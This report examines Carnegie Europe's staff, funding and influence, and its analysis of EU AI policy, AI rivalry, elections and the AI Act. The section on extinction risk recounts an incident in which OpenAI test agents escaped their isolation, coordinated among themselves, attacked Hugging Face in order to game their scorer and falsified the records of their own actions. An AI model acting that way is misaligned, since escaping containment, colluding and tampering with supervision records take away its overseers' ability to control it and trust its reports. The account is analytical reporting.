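# Carnegie Europe: its analysis of EU AI policy and technology geopolitics

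## The Brussels office: people, money, publications and influence

Carnegie Europe is a think tank in Brussels that studies European foreign and security policy. It is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. Carnegie Europe also publishes papers on artificial intelligence, most of them by Raluca Csernatoni. They cover democracy, defence, great-power rivalry over AI, and the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The weight these papers deserve depends mainly on their arguments, but also on the institution behind them and its funders.

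### Founding and directors

The Endowment opened the centre in 2007. Its president at the time, Jessica Mathews, wanted to make Carnegie the first global think tank, with research centres in the regions it wrote about. Carnegie already had a Moscow centre, which dated from 1994 and which the Russian government forced to close in 2022. It opened centres in Beirut in 2006, Beijing in 2010 and, after Mathews had left, New Delhi in 2016. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Jan Techau to Lead Carnegie Europe* (2011), which announced a new director for Brussels, Mathews described the centre's purpose as fostering "fresh thinking on the regional and global issues shaping Europe's role in the world". Carnegie Europe now also aims to bring a global perspective to Brussels and a European perspective to audiences elsewhere.

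Four people have directed the centre. Fabrice Pothier was the founding director, according to the Martens Centre's *Fabrice Pothier*, and later ran policy planning in the private office of NATO's secretary general. Jan Techau, who came from the research division of the NATO Defense College, held the post from March 2011 to August 2016, according to Forum 2000's *Jan Techau*. Tomáš Valášek took over on 3 April 2017 after nearly four years as Slovakia's ambassador to NATO, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Europe Announces New Director* (2017). The present director, Rosa Balfour, was due to start in April 2020, according to AALEP's *Review of New Appointments (First Six Months 2020)* (2020), a list that the lobbyists' association took from Politico.

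The three men who preceded Balfour all worked for NATO or represented a country there. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Rosa Balfour* describes a career in research, most recently at the German Marshall Fund, another American think tank with a Brussels office. The centre has focused on security and defence from the start, and it came to technology largely through that work.

### Csernatoni and the link with Washington

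Raluca Csernatoni, the centre's main writer on AI, is a fellow working on European security and defence, with a focus on what officials call emerging and disruptive technologies, including AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's page *Raluca Csernatoni*, she is also a professor at the Brussels School of Governance, part of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and has a doctorate in international relations from Central European University. Given this background, her papers are likely to be stronger on strategy and institutions than on how the models work.

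The Endowment also runs a Technology and International Affairs Program from Washington. The Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* lists it and the Europe programme as separate research programmes, neither under the other. Carnegie therefore publishes work on AI from both Washington and Brussels, and the Washington programme has published on subjects close to Csernatoni's, including a paper on AI standards. The Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy, and the notice at the foot of its pages attributes views to the authors alone, expressly excluding staff and trustees. It is therefore nearly always wrong to attribute a view to Carnegie itself, and its scholars can contradict each other on the AI Act.

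The Endowment's funding policy bars donors from approving drafts in advance, but it does not specify which editor or committee at the Endowment approves them. Carnegie Europe has an advisory council, and the Endowment has a board of trustees chaired by the former American ambassador Jane Hartley. Neither the funding policy nor the centre's description of itself gives those bodies a say over individual papers.

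The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced on 11 June 2026 that Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, would succeed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its eleventh president on 28 September. The World Economic Forum's *Avril Haines* confirms that she took office in September. William Burns, president before Cuéllar, left to direct the CIA. European readers of papers about dependence on American technology may want to know about these links to US intelligence, though the links are not evidence that anyone in Washington steers what the Brussels office writes.

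### Money and conflicts of interest

In the year to June 2024, the Endowment took in $86.8 million and spent $52.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace*, which draws on American tax filings. It held assets of $569 million against liabilities of $42.7 million. The following year, it took in $49.7 million and spent $53.7 million. But its net assets equal about ten years' spending, which leaves it fairly free to turn down donors whose terms it dislikes.

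The Brussels centre works on a much smaller scale and leans on fewer givers. It joined the EU Transparency Register, the public database of organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions, in September 2015. LobbyFacts' *Carnegie Europe* (2024), a copy of the entry as it stood on 6 December 2024, lists 19 people doing the equivalent of 14.25 full-time jobs. For the year to June 2024 the centre declared these major contributions:

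| Contributor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | €302,816 |
| Jörn Rausing, a Swedish businessman | €227,685 |
| Service for Foreign Policy Instruments, "contribution" | €135,987 |
| Service for Foreign Policy Instruments, "grant" | €135,897 |

The Service for Foreign Policy Instruments is the European Commission department that pays for the EU's foreign policy projects. Its two entries in the table differ only in the order of two digits, which looks like one payment entered twice. The Commission supplied about a third of the money in the table if both entries are real, and about a fifth if one is a mistake. The table covers only large contributions, so the Commission's share of the whole budget is probably lower.

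A private foundation has also funded the AI work. According to an older version of the Carnegie Endowment's page *Raluca Csernatoni*, a "McGovern AI Grant" funded "The EU's Techno-Politics of AI", a project Csernatoni led. The grant came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy whose fortune comes from technology publishing. The foundation also supported her 2025 paper on the AI Act. Because it promotes the beneficial use of AI, it has a general stake in how people talk about AI, but that is a weaker interest than a company's stake in a particular clause of a law.

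Much of the Commission's funding for Carnegie Europe appears to go to EU Cyber Direct, a project that supports the EU's diplomacy on cyber security. EU Cyber Direct's *Supporting the EU’s cyber diplomacy* names the Service for Foreign Policy Instruments as funder and the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy research agency, as coordinator, working with Carnegie Europe. Balfour is the project coordinator and Csernatoni the team leader on new technologies. The project started in 2018 with other partners and without Carnegie Europe, which Leiden University's *EU Cyber Diplomacy Initiative (EU Cyber Direct)* lists as a partner in the phase from 2021 to 2024.

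The project combines ordinary research with work that is closer to advocacy. The EU Institute for Security Studies' leaflet for prospective partners, *EU Cyber Direct* (2025), lists building other countries' capacities and "sharing knowledge about the EU's standards, policies and good practices" among the project's aims. So the scholar who assesses European technology policy for Carnegie also has a leading role in a project that explains European policy abroad on the Commission's behalf, and her director coordinates it. At her university she works on a second EU-funded project, on digital partnerships with the Indo-Pacific.

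The funding is more likely to shape the work gradually than to make anyone change a finding. An author may choose subjects that the Commission already cares about, or assume that the EU should do more and argue only over how. Anyone whose next grant depends on the goodwill of officials also has some reason to criticise them gently. However, the funder here is the Commission's foreign policy service, which did not draft the AI Act. Csernatoni's 2025 paper also criticises the Commission's turn towards deregulation, which is some evidence that the money has not secured her agreement.

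The safeguards against donor influence are mostly the Endowment's own. Its funding policy bars donors from choosing who takes part in a project or influencing its findings, and Carnegie refuses any money that could be seen as a fee for a service. It publishes a yearly list of donors by size of gift. Anonymous gifts need the board's approval, and the Endowment calls them rare. These are good rules for preventing obvious interference, but they do less about donors choosing which projects to fund. It also takes a generous reading of the ban on paid services to allow a grant under which the centre helps run workshops and outreach for EU diplomacy.

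Papers from EU Cyber Direct carry a further notice. *Cyber accountability building* (Calderaro, 2024) has a typical one, which states that the authors are solely responsible for the contents and that the contents do not reflect the EU's position. The notice protects the Commission from embarrassment at least as much as it protects the author's independence.

The Transparency Register provides some enforcement from outside Carnegie. The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions* reports that the register's secretariat suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank with links to Viktor Orbán, after a complaint that it had failed to disclose its budget and funders. MCC Brussels denied wrongdoing. The register can punish a failure to disclose, but readers have to judge for themselves whether a properly disclosed grant has influenced a paper.

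### Strategic Europe and its expert polls

The centre publishes long papers and *Strategic Europe*, a blog of short commentary on foreign policy. For years the blog's best-known feature was "Judy Asks", in which the editor, the Irish journalist Judy Dempsey, asked a few experts the same question and published their answers. Rym Momtaz now edits its successor, "Taking the Pulse", which has the same format.

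The 12 November 2026 edition of Carnegie Europe's *Taking the Pulse* (2026) shows the method well, although it is about funding Ukraine rather than AI. Momtaz asked whether Europe could fund Ukraine without using the Russian central bank reserves that European governments have immobilised. Federico Lupo-Pasini, a professor of financial law at Durham, wrote that it could, but that it should use the assets anyway to show that the EU is willing to use its financial power as a weapon. Eric Ciaramella of the Carnegie Endowment thought confiscation was too difficult, legally and politically, to help Kyiv in time. He preferred new loans based on the assets, which would stay where they are.

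Another contributor, Nicolas Véron of the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, put support from the EU and its members at €200 billion between February 2022 and August 2026, slightly under 0.25 percent of the EU's GDP a year, and concluded that Europeans could easily afford to continue. Élie Tenenbaum of the French institute IFRI, also a contributor, agreed that they could afford it. He added that a good part of the money now comes back to European arms makers, and complained that some countries, France in particular, leave others to pay.

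All four thought Europe could find the money, but they disagreed over whether it should leave the Russian assets alone. Their answers are a useful guide to the arguments, but they don't measure opinion, even among experts, because the editor picks the respondents and may well pick people who disagree. One of these four works for the Endowment, and the loans he recommended came from an article written for Carnegie Europe the month before. Likewise, when respondents are divided on a question about AI, it may only be because Momtaz invited people with opposing views.

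### Influence on policy

*Think tanks and impact* (On Think Tanks, 2025) reports a survey in which 70 percent of participating think tanks claimed direct influence on policy. It also describes growing unease in the profession about how to measure such influence. Measurement is difficult largely because "influence" can mean anything from publishing a paper to changing a law.

A think tank can easily show what it has published, but publishing counts for less than it did. In *Mission over Model*, Baer (2026), who oversees the Endowment's nearly 300 researchers, recalls a time when Carnegie could print a report, drop copies at Senate offices and expect the *New York Times* to take an interest, because good overviews of hard policy problems were scarce. The internet has since made such overviews easy to distribute, and AI has made them easy to write. Baer admits that much of Carnegie's output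 was a synthesis of other people's work, the kind AI can most readily replace, and suspects that Carnegie may do its job better by publishing less. The problem is acute for policy papers on AI, because people in Brussels already have plenty to read about the AI Act.

Access to officials is better documented. LobbyFacts lists 29 meetings between Carnegie Europe and senior Commission figures since December 2014, at most a few a year, and warns that some may be counted twice. The centre's register entry lists climate, external relations, foreign and security policy, and institutional affairs as the EU files it follows. It omits digital policy, although Csernatoni was already publishing on AI when the centre made that declaration. EU Cyber Direct probably brings more regular contact, through consultations with governments and an annual round of events, but its subject is conduct in cyberspace,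 and the Commission funds these exchanges.

A citation in an official document would be firmer evidence of influence. Neither the centre's description of itself nor Csernatoni's Carnegie biography mentions one for her work on AI, and think tanks normally publicise such citations. Even a citation could be weak evidence, because the drafter may have only needed a source for a footnote.

The case that this work changed policy is weaker still, partly because of timing. EU negotiators settled the main text of the AI Act in December 2023, and Csernatoni's main papers on AI came out in 2024 and 2025, too late to shape it. They could at most have affected how the EU applied or amended the law. Showing that would require a proposal she made before the Commission did, and some evidence of how it reached the Commission. There is no such evidence on the public record.

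Rankings don't show how much influence the Brussels office has. The University of Pennsylvania's index for 2019 placed the Carnegie Endowment first among the world's think tanks, but the index measures reputation among people in the field, and it does so for the whole Endowment, of which the Brussels office is a small part.

Balfour discussed the purpose of think tanks in *What Are Think Tanks For?* (2017), written after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. She returned to the question in a May 2026 keynote, which the research network On Think Tanks summarised in *Do think tanks matter?* (2026). She argues that think tanks matter more as trust in expertise falls, because somebody has to explain policy choices to the public and public discontent to policymakers. She also wants experts to ask whether their challengers might have a point. Her case for why societies need think tanks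 includes no measured example of one changing a decision, and the need for them is poor evidence that existing ones are effective.

In the most concrete part of the speech, Balfour said that governments and donors are moving funds from diplomacy, development and social policy to security and defence. Carnegie Europe is better placed for this shift than many institutes because its main writer on AI is already a defence specialist. The shift also makes its next paper on AI more likely to be about weapons, and a rule against donors reading drafts would not prevent that.

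## The 2024 papers on AI rivalry and on democracy

In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Csernatoni (2024) asked whether the EU could lead on AI while the United States and China outspent it. The paper appeared in March, three months after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Two shorter articles followed that year, one on international AI summits and one on elections. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported all three.

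### Technopolitics and its two narratives

The central term of the March paper is technopolitics, meaning that politics and AI shape each other. Governments, companies, norms and popular stories about the future influence which systems get built, and those systems then change who holds power. Csernatoni therefore rejects the idea that AI is neutral. The people who fund, design and use AI build their interests into it, and a few governments, large companies and groups of experts have far more say than everyone else.

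She pays most attention to the stories, which she calls narratives and sorts into two kinds. Narratives of power present AI as a source of national strength, so that countries must race for it or decline. Narratives of disruption present it as an unstoppable upheaval, whether it ends in prosperity or catastrophe. Both kinds make one future look inevitable, and that belief can help bring it about, since a government that expects an arms race has a reason to start spending on one. Her European example is Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, who said in 2019 that Europe needed "mastery and ownership" of key technologies, including AI. In 2023 von der Leyen quoted a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

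She asks who benefits from both kinds of narrative, and answers mostly in general terms that powerful actors use them to steer money and political attention. She doesn't trace any one narrative from the company or ministry that promoted it to a decision it changed. She comes closest with France, whose government argued during the AI Act negotiations that strict rules would hold back French start-ups such as Mistral AI. The beneficiary is much easier to identify there than with a claim like "AI will transform the economy", which suits almost everyone who makes it.

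### Europe between the United States and China

The European Commission wants Europe to lead in developing AI and to write the rules that the rest of the world adopts. She grants that parts of the AI Act may influence global markets, because companies want to sell in Europe. But she doubts that European rules alone can become the world's standard when China and others are writing their own. The EU also lacks a common foreign policy on AI, and its members disagree about how strict to be. Above all, it lacks large technology companies and the money to build them. She finds little evidence that the EU can achieve either technological sovereignty or global leadership in AI.

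The investment figures she used are now out of date. In 2022 private investors put $47.4 billion into AI in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. For Europe she used other measures. The Commission's monitoring service estimated that the EU invested €13–16 billion in AI in 2020, about half the American level. Europe also attracted 12 percent of the world's venture capital and private equity for AI between 2015 and 2022, compared with 40 percent for the United States.

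The American lead has since grown much larger. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, six times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the survey she had used. Stanford HAI puts that at 23 times China's total, which implies about $12.4 billion for China, slightly less than in 2022. The comparison overstates the American lead because private figures miss much of the money from Chinese state-backed funds, which invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

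So her pessimism about European leadership has held up well, but her remedy looks weaker. She wrote that the EU would have to back its talk of sovereignty with significant funding, and European governments have indeed spent little. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, which was outside the EU for much of that time. But the US government spent only about $20.4 billion on contracts and grants over the same years, and private investors in the United States spent fourteen times as much in 2025 alone. Matching US government spending would have closed very little of the gap. A Commission report that she cites had already called in 2022 for deeper European capital markets to attract private money.

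In the March paper, Csernatoni also argues that who is winning an AI arms race matters less than the belief among governments and companies that they are in one, because that belief tempts them to cut corners on safety. Despite their rivalry, the United States and China were each other's most important research partners, and their joint projects quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 before the growth slowed. She advises the EU to work closely with the United States without making that cooperation a campaign against China, and to build ties with countries such as India, Japan and South Korea.

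In 2024 Csernatoni still called the United States the EU's closest ally. *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), which she wrote with Patryk Pawlak, a visiting scholar at Carnegie Europe, described "strategic divergence" between the two, with Washington treating advanced AI as a military and cyber asset and Brussels relying on regulation. One of the paper's examples is an American export-control order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw them from everyone until 1 July. The interruption was short, but it showed that Europeans could lose access to the best models through a decision they had no part in.

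### Overlapping rules and AI summits

No single body governs AI internationally. Csernatoni describes a regime complex, a term from international relations for a set of overlapping agreements and institutions. By early 2024 it included principles from the OECD and UNESCO, a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, a declaration from the British summit at Bletchley Park and a new UN advisory body. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting a treaty. Csernatoni observes that technology companies favour voluntary principles or soft rules and resist binding law. Competition from these other frameworks also hurts the EU, which counts on other countries copying its laws.

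By October she was more impatient. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) argued that states, international bodies and companies were competing to write the rules, and that the summits had become "pageantry". The 2023 Bletchley meeting acknowledged serious risks, and at Seoul in 2024 sixteen AI companies promised to publish their safety protocols, but neither meeting produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. A binding agreement is a severe test, since she concedes that the Bletchley declaration never aimed at enforceable rules.

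Her preferred model also has weaknesses. She praises the Council of Europe's treaty, by then complete, as the first legally binding one on AI, but notes that it lacks a robust way to report on compliance or enforce it. So a binding treaty can be quite weak, and a company that publishes its safety protocol under a voluntary promise may give outsiders more to check than a government that has signed a vague convention.

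She proposes a division of labour to reduce the overlap. Summits would push for binding treaties on the riskiest technologies, the Council of Europe would concentrate on human rights, and the UN would work on unequal access to AI. The EU would promote its approach through the OECD, the G7 and similar bodies. This is sensible, but she doesn't explain who would assign the roles, or why governments that are competing to set the rules would accept them.

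She also predicted in the article that the next summit, which France was to host in 2025, would push safety aside, because France had already played down safety in favour of economic growth. She was right. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that the summit turned to boosterism and exposed deep divisions over how to govern AI.

Turbov (2026) sees these forums more favourably. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, he argues that the fixation on American and Chinese competition hides a good deal of cooperation, because many forums are converging on ways to use AI against shared problems without demanding uniform rules. He may well be right, but agreement on how to use AI would not restrain a developer that takes dangerous risks, and Csernatoni wants the summits to provide that restraint.

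### Extinction risk and the Hugging Face incident

The March paper discusses extinction mainly in one paragraph. Csernatoni writes that it has become uncontroversial to think AI could cause human extinction. She then places the idea among "dystopian narratives of disruption", which she calls popular and contested, and refers to "growing fears and superstitions" about a superintelligence taking over. She says the first step in demystifying such narratives is to collect more concrete evidence on whether AI poses an existential risk. She considers it equally important to ask where the narratives come from and whom they serve.

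These two tasks are not equally important for finding out whether the danger is real. Evidence helps answer that question. The interests of the people who warn about the danger do not, although they are a good reason to check the claim carefully. Companies can also have an interest in either answer, since one AI company may gain prestige by describing its product as dangerously powerful, while another may gain by persuading legislators that the danger is science fiction. In her introduction she even calls it imperative to debunk narratives of power and disruption "whether they are true or false", but it makes little sense to debunk a true narrative.

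Her conclusion is much less dismissive. She warns that competitors are rushing ahead with a technology that nobody fully understands or controls, without a matching effort to make it safe, and that a détente "may be crucial to humanity's long-term prosperity and safety". Many of the people whose warnings she had treated as narratives would agree. She leaves the question of extinction open and asks for evidence, which was reasonable in early 2024.

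Some evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. It intended them to work isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The March paper had listed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among the start-ups France wanted to protect.

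Most of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, so they could trick the scorer. Some recognised that this went beyond their assignment and joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The inquiry was limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, although they describe those agents as often unreliable.

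OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees on the essentials and calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents gained nothing, because the real scorer never ran the check they were trying to beat.

The incident is the kind of concrete evidence Csernatoni had asked for. It supplies real cases of several steps in the argument for catastrophic risk that a sceptic in 2024 could fairly call speculative. Systems pursuing a goal broke out of their containment, cooperated without permission and tampered with the records that people use to supervise them. This does not prove that AI will cause extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score, they ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI eventually stopped them.

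Küsters takes a narrower view in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, a note for the think tank cep, and locates the danger in the freedom people grant a model rather than in the model itself. This is only half convincing, since these agents got open internet access and a way to talk to each other without OpenAI granting them either. One of the outside investigators is more alarmed, and warns in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that there may not be another warning shot.

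By then the tone of Carnegie Europe's own work had changed. Csernatoni and Pawlak published their paper on 6 July, two days before the agents set up the message board on which they later organised the attack. The paper describes loss of control as a risk distinct from human misuse. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that misaligned goals, manipulation by outsiders or failures that spread from agent to agent could turn tools into "semi-independent threat actors" that are hard to shut down. They explain that training by reward produces systems that are indifferent to the means they use and exploit loopholes in the rules around them. They write about cyber attacks, not extinction, but they treat the danger as a practical problem and do not discuss whose interests the warning serves.

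Two of the paper's judgements already look doubtful. Csernatoni and Pawlak thought that the most advanced systems still struggled with long-term planning and recovering from errors, but OpenAI's agents kept up a joint campaign for days. Csernatoni and Pawlak also argue that the EU puts too much weight on model developers and too little on the organisations that deploy the models. But the Hugging Face attack started inside a developer, and OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible, so duties on deployers would not have covered it. The safeguards they recommend, such as live monitoring and a power to suspend agents whose behaviour changes, would also be useful inside the laboratories.

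### AI and elections

Csernatoni's December paper, *Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?* (2024), examines harms that had already begun. The most familiar is the faked image, video or recording of a politician. AI makes such fakes easy to produce, and social media algorithms spread them before anyone checks them, leaving voters misled about a candidate or cynical about the whole election. Her examples include fake audio of the Slovak opposition leader Michal Šimečka and a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump, which Trump reposted. Women in politics face more such fakes than men, often sexualised ones.

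Foreign governments can use the same tools on a larger scale. They can write propaganda with chatbots and machine-translate it into any language. Harvesting data from people's browsing and social media, which she calls "demos scraping", lets them tailor the message to the reader. Ordinary chatbots can also spread propaganda, and she cites a finding by the monitoring service NewsGuard that they repeated Russian falsehoods. Authoritarian governments also use AI to watch their own citizens, and China sells digital infrastructure to other governments that want to do the same.

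AI also does slower harm to public knowledge. As AI output fills the internet, later models train on it, and what people read increasingly reflects earlier machine output instead of new human work. Trustworthy sources become harder to find, and people may stop trusting even those.

She shows convincingly that fakes circulated. But she doesn't estimate how many people believed them or show that they changed a result, and her claim that AI-driven campaigns could tip close elections depends on such evidence. Some of her examples hardly involve deception. In Argentina, both leading presidential candidates used AI images to mock each other, which voters could recognise as mockery. In Romania, the suspicion was that TikTok's algorithm had favoured a far-right candidate, and an algorithm can favour videos made without AI.

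The article is also the kind of disruption narrative she had told readers in March to question. It includes the claim that "the stakes could not be higher", but no discussion of whom that claim serves and no call for the concrete evidence she had wanted on extinction. In her later work, she seems more interested in how such influence operates. According to Carnegie Europe (2026), *Assessing Information Ecosystems*, her paper with Alicia Wanless, urges governments to look more deeply at the dynamics beneath hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war).

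She argues that governments should make companies legally and financially responsible for synthetic content, and require watermarks or other proof of where content came from. Platforms, she says, should detect and label fakes and slow their spread. Schools and public campaigns should teach people how manipulation works, as Finland does in its national AI courses and Google does in short videos that show viewers common tricks before they encounter them.

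Csernatoni acknowledges that visible watermarks can spoil a work, hidden ones are easy to tamper with, detection tends to lag behind forgery, and even trained experts struggle to spot a fake. A watermark also shows only that a machine made something, whether or not it is false, and a foreign intelligence service will use a tool that adds no watermark. Labels would do most to reduce careless sharing by people with nothing to hide. Against the foreign campaigns that worry her most, slowing the spread of suspicious material and teaching people to expect it are more likely to work, because neither depends on the forger's cooperation.

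### The European Democracy Hub

Carnegie Europe has also worked on democracy through the European Democracy Hub, a research centre it set up with the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy in practice. The Hub dates from 2021, according to Carnegie Europe's *European Democracy Hub*. The European Partnership for Democracy explains that donors had little way of knowing who was funding what in this field and had no reliable data on it. The Hub now collects figures on European spending and publishes reports and an annual review. Its "about" page still calls it a joint initiative of the two organisations, but in March 2026 its home page described it as continuing their work, so Carnegie Europe's present role is a little unclear.

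The European Democracy Hub's work touches digital technology through the European Democracy Shield, an EU programme against foreign interference and online manipulation. *European Democracy Support Annual Review 2025* (Youngs, Viudes Egea and colleagues, 2026) covers the Shield. According to the Hub's summary, the Shield brought advances and new measures, but it is also listed among the year's five worst developments for democracy because it left weaknesses unaddressed. The list also includes the disappearance of the democracy budget from the proposal for the EU's next long-term budget. The report includes these criticisms even though the EU helped to pay for it.

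Richard Youngs, the review's lead author, makes a broader criticism in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He argues that the EU's drive for competitiveness and its efforts to restrain large technology companies may be necessary but have pushed democracy to the margins of its technology policy. He wants a strategy for "tech citizenship" alongside the one for technological sovereignty, with more support for projects that use technology to give people new ways to take part in politics. The December article has almost nothing on that possibility, since it treats AI almost entirely as a threat to democracy.

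## The 2025 paper on the AI Act, deregulation and digital sovereignty

Csernatoni's main paper on the AI Act, *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025), is also about the EU's drive for competitiveness. She argues that Europe is weak in AI mainly because it lacks capital, still has 27 national markets instead of one, and depends on foreign infrastructure. She does not think its laws are the main obstacle. If she is right, loosening those laws would reduce protection for citizens without fixing the weakness.

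### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is essentially a product safety law. Martens (2024) explains in *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis for Bruegel, that it sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people, wherever their developers are. Most applications count as minimal risk and carry no duties. Companies that offer chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or public services, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight before they go on sale. The Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour and treating them accordingly).

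This scheme suits a product with one purpose, but the models behind chatbots have many uses. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Their developers have to document them, summarise the training data and respect EU copyright law. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber attacks.

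The AI Act leaves much open to interpretation. For example, it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system but doesn't specify what that involves. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), a paper for Carnegie's technology programme in Washington, describes how technical standards are meant to fill these gaps. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, which give companies detailed instructions. Following them is voluntary, but a company that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume it has met the matching part of the law. Without a standard, a company has to guess what the law requires, and the regulator may disagree.

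Article 2 of the Act exempts AI used for national security. Csernatoni writes that this effectively permits mass surveillance at protests and borders, and she attributes the exemption mainly to a group of governments led by France. Her claim about mass surveillance goes a little too far, because constitutions and European human rights law still apply to exempt systems, and ordinary police work stays within the Act. The danger is that a government can avoid the Act's checks by calling its surveillance a matter of national security, a claim outsiders can rarely test.

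### Do rules or capital hold Europe back?

Most of Csernatoni's figures come from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. American developers had produced 73 percent of the world's foundation models (large models that others build on) since 2017, and Chinese developers 15 percent. In the EU, 11 percent of firms used AI, against a 2030 target of 75 percent. Citing another source, she adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70 percent of the European cloud market and that the largest European provider has 2 percent.

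These figures show that European AI is short of money, but not why. The AI Act's timing helps her case, although she doesn't use it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so it placed no duties on anyone in 2023. But investors knew it was coming, because the Commission had proposed it in 2021.

The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* allows a better test of whether regulation explains the gap in AI investment. Between 2020 and 2025, AI received 34 percent of America's €1.33 trillion in venture capital (about €452 billion) and 18 percent of Europe's €252 billion (about €45 billion). If Europe had matched the American share, it would have invested about €86 billion in AI, still less than a fifth of the American sum. Most of the gap therefore comes from the small size of European venture capital in general, which a law about AI cannot explain.

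Her defence of the rules themselves is weaker. She is right that the Act leaves most AI systems alone. But she also claims that critics' arguments are often imported from America to mislead European start-ups. Coming from America would not make those arguments wrong, and the case for deregulation also has European roots. According to *Deregulatory avant-garde?*, an article on the EU's smaller members, many of the governments now leading the push for deregulation already had doubts about EU digital laws when others were celebrating them.

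She also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors before they start, and that some start-ups choose safer projects or move abroad. This damages her case, because it means the shortage of capital is partly a result of regulation, or at least of what people believe about it, and she can't treat the two as separate explanations. She doesn't estimate how many founders this puts off.

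The strongest opposing case comes from Draghi, whose figures she uses. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), a speech one year after his report, he cited research that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones. He complained that national governments add requirements to it and that it is unclear which public web data companies may use for training. He thought the AI Act's first rules had caused no major complications, but wanted to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. Martens adds that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, which may stick to small models to stay below the threshold for systemic risk.

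Draghi's argument also undermines the contrast between bad rules and fragmented markets, because rules can cause the fragmentation, as when a start-up faces a different version of the privacy rules in every country. Csernatoni accepts that simpler, more uniform rules would help, but she says much less about this than about the dangers of deregulation.

A good reply to Draghi can draw largely on his own speech. He also wants more public investment, cheaper energy, joint borrowing and public contracts for European suppliers, which would hardly be necessary if regulation were the main problem. A 20 percent difference in the cost of data can't explain a tenfold difference in investment. His strongest evidence concerns the GDPR, so it gives little support for loosening the AI Act. Csernatoni argues instead that strict privacy rules build trust, which leads people to share better data, but she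 offers no evidence that this happens. She is probably right that rules are not Europe's main obstacle, though they matter more than she acknowledges.

### The AI liability directive

Csernatoni's main example of deregulation is the AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and abandoned in its work programme for 2025. The AI Act sets conditions for putting a system on the market, while the directive would have covered compensation after a system had harmed someone. Its presumption of causality would have relieved victims of having to prove exactly how the system caused the harm.

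Suppose a bank refuses a baker a loan because an outside developer's credit-scoring system scored her badly, and she borrows elsewhere, paying €6,000 more in interest. A regulator later finds that the developer trained the system on faulty records of self-employed people, in breach of the AI Act. To win damages from the developer in an ordinary negligence case, the baker has to prove the breach, her loss, and that the breach caused the loss. Causation is the hardest of these to prove, because the developer can argue that she would have scored badly on correct data too, and only the developer has the model and records needed to check.

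Under the proposed directive, she would still have had to prove the breach, show that it was reasonably likely to have affected her score, and show that the score cost her the loan and the extra interest. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the bad score. The developer could have rebutted this presumption, for example by retraining the system on correct records and showing that her score stayed low. The presumption would thus have left the company, which understood the system, to explain the score. But it didn't guarantee her compensation, and national law would still have decided whether she could claim for a purely financial loss.

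Csernatoni writes that scrapping the directive "erases critical legal safeguards" and leaves victims with "risks without rights". Both phrases are exaggerations. The EU had never adopted the directive, so nobody lost an existing right. Victims can still sue under national law, and in 2024 the EU revised its product liability rules to cover software that injures people or damages property. Those rules don't help the baker, though, and Csernatoni correctly identifies financial loss as a gap, along with discrimination and breaches of personal rights.

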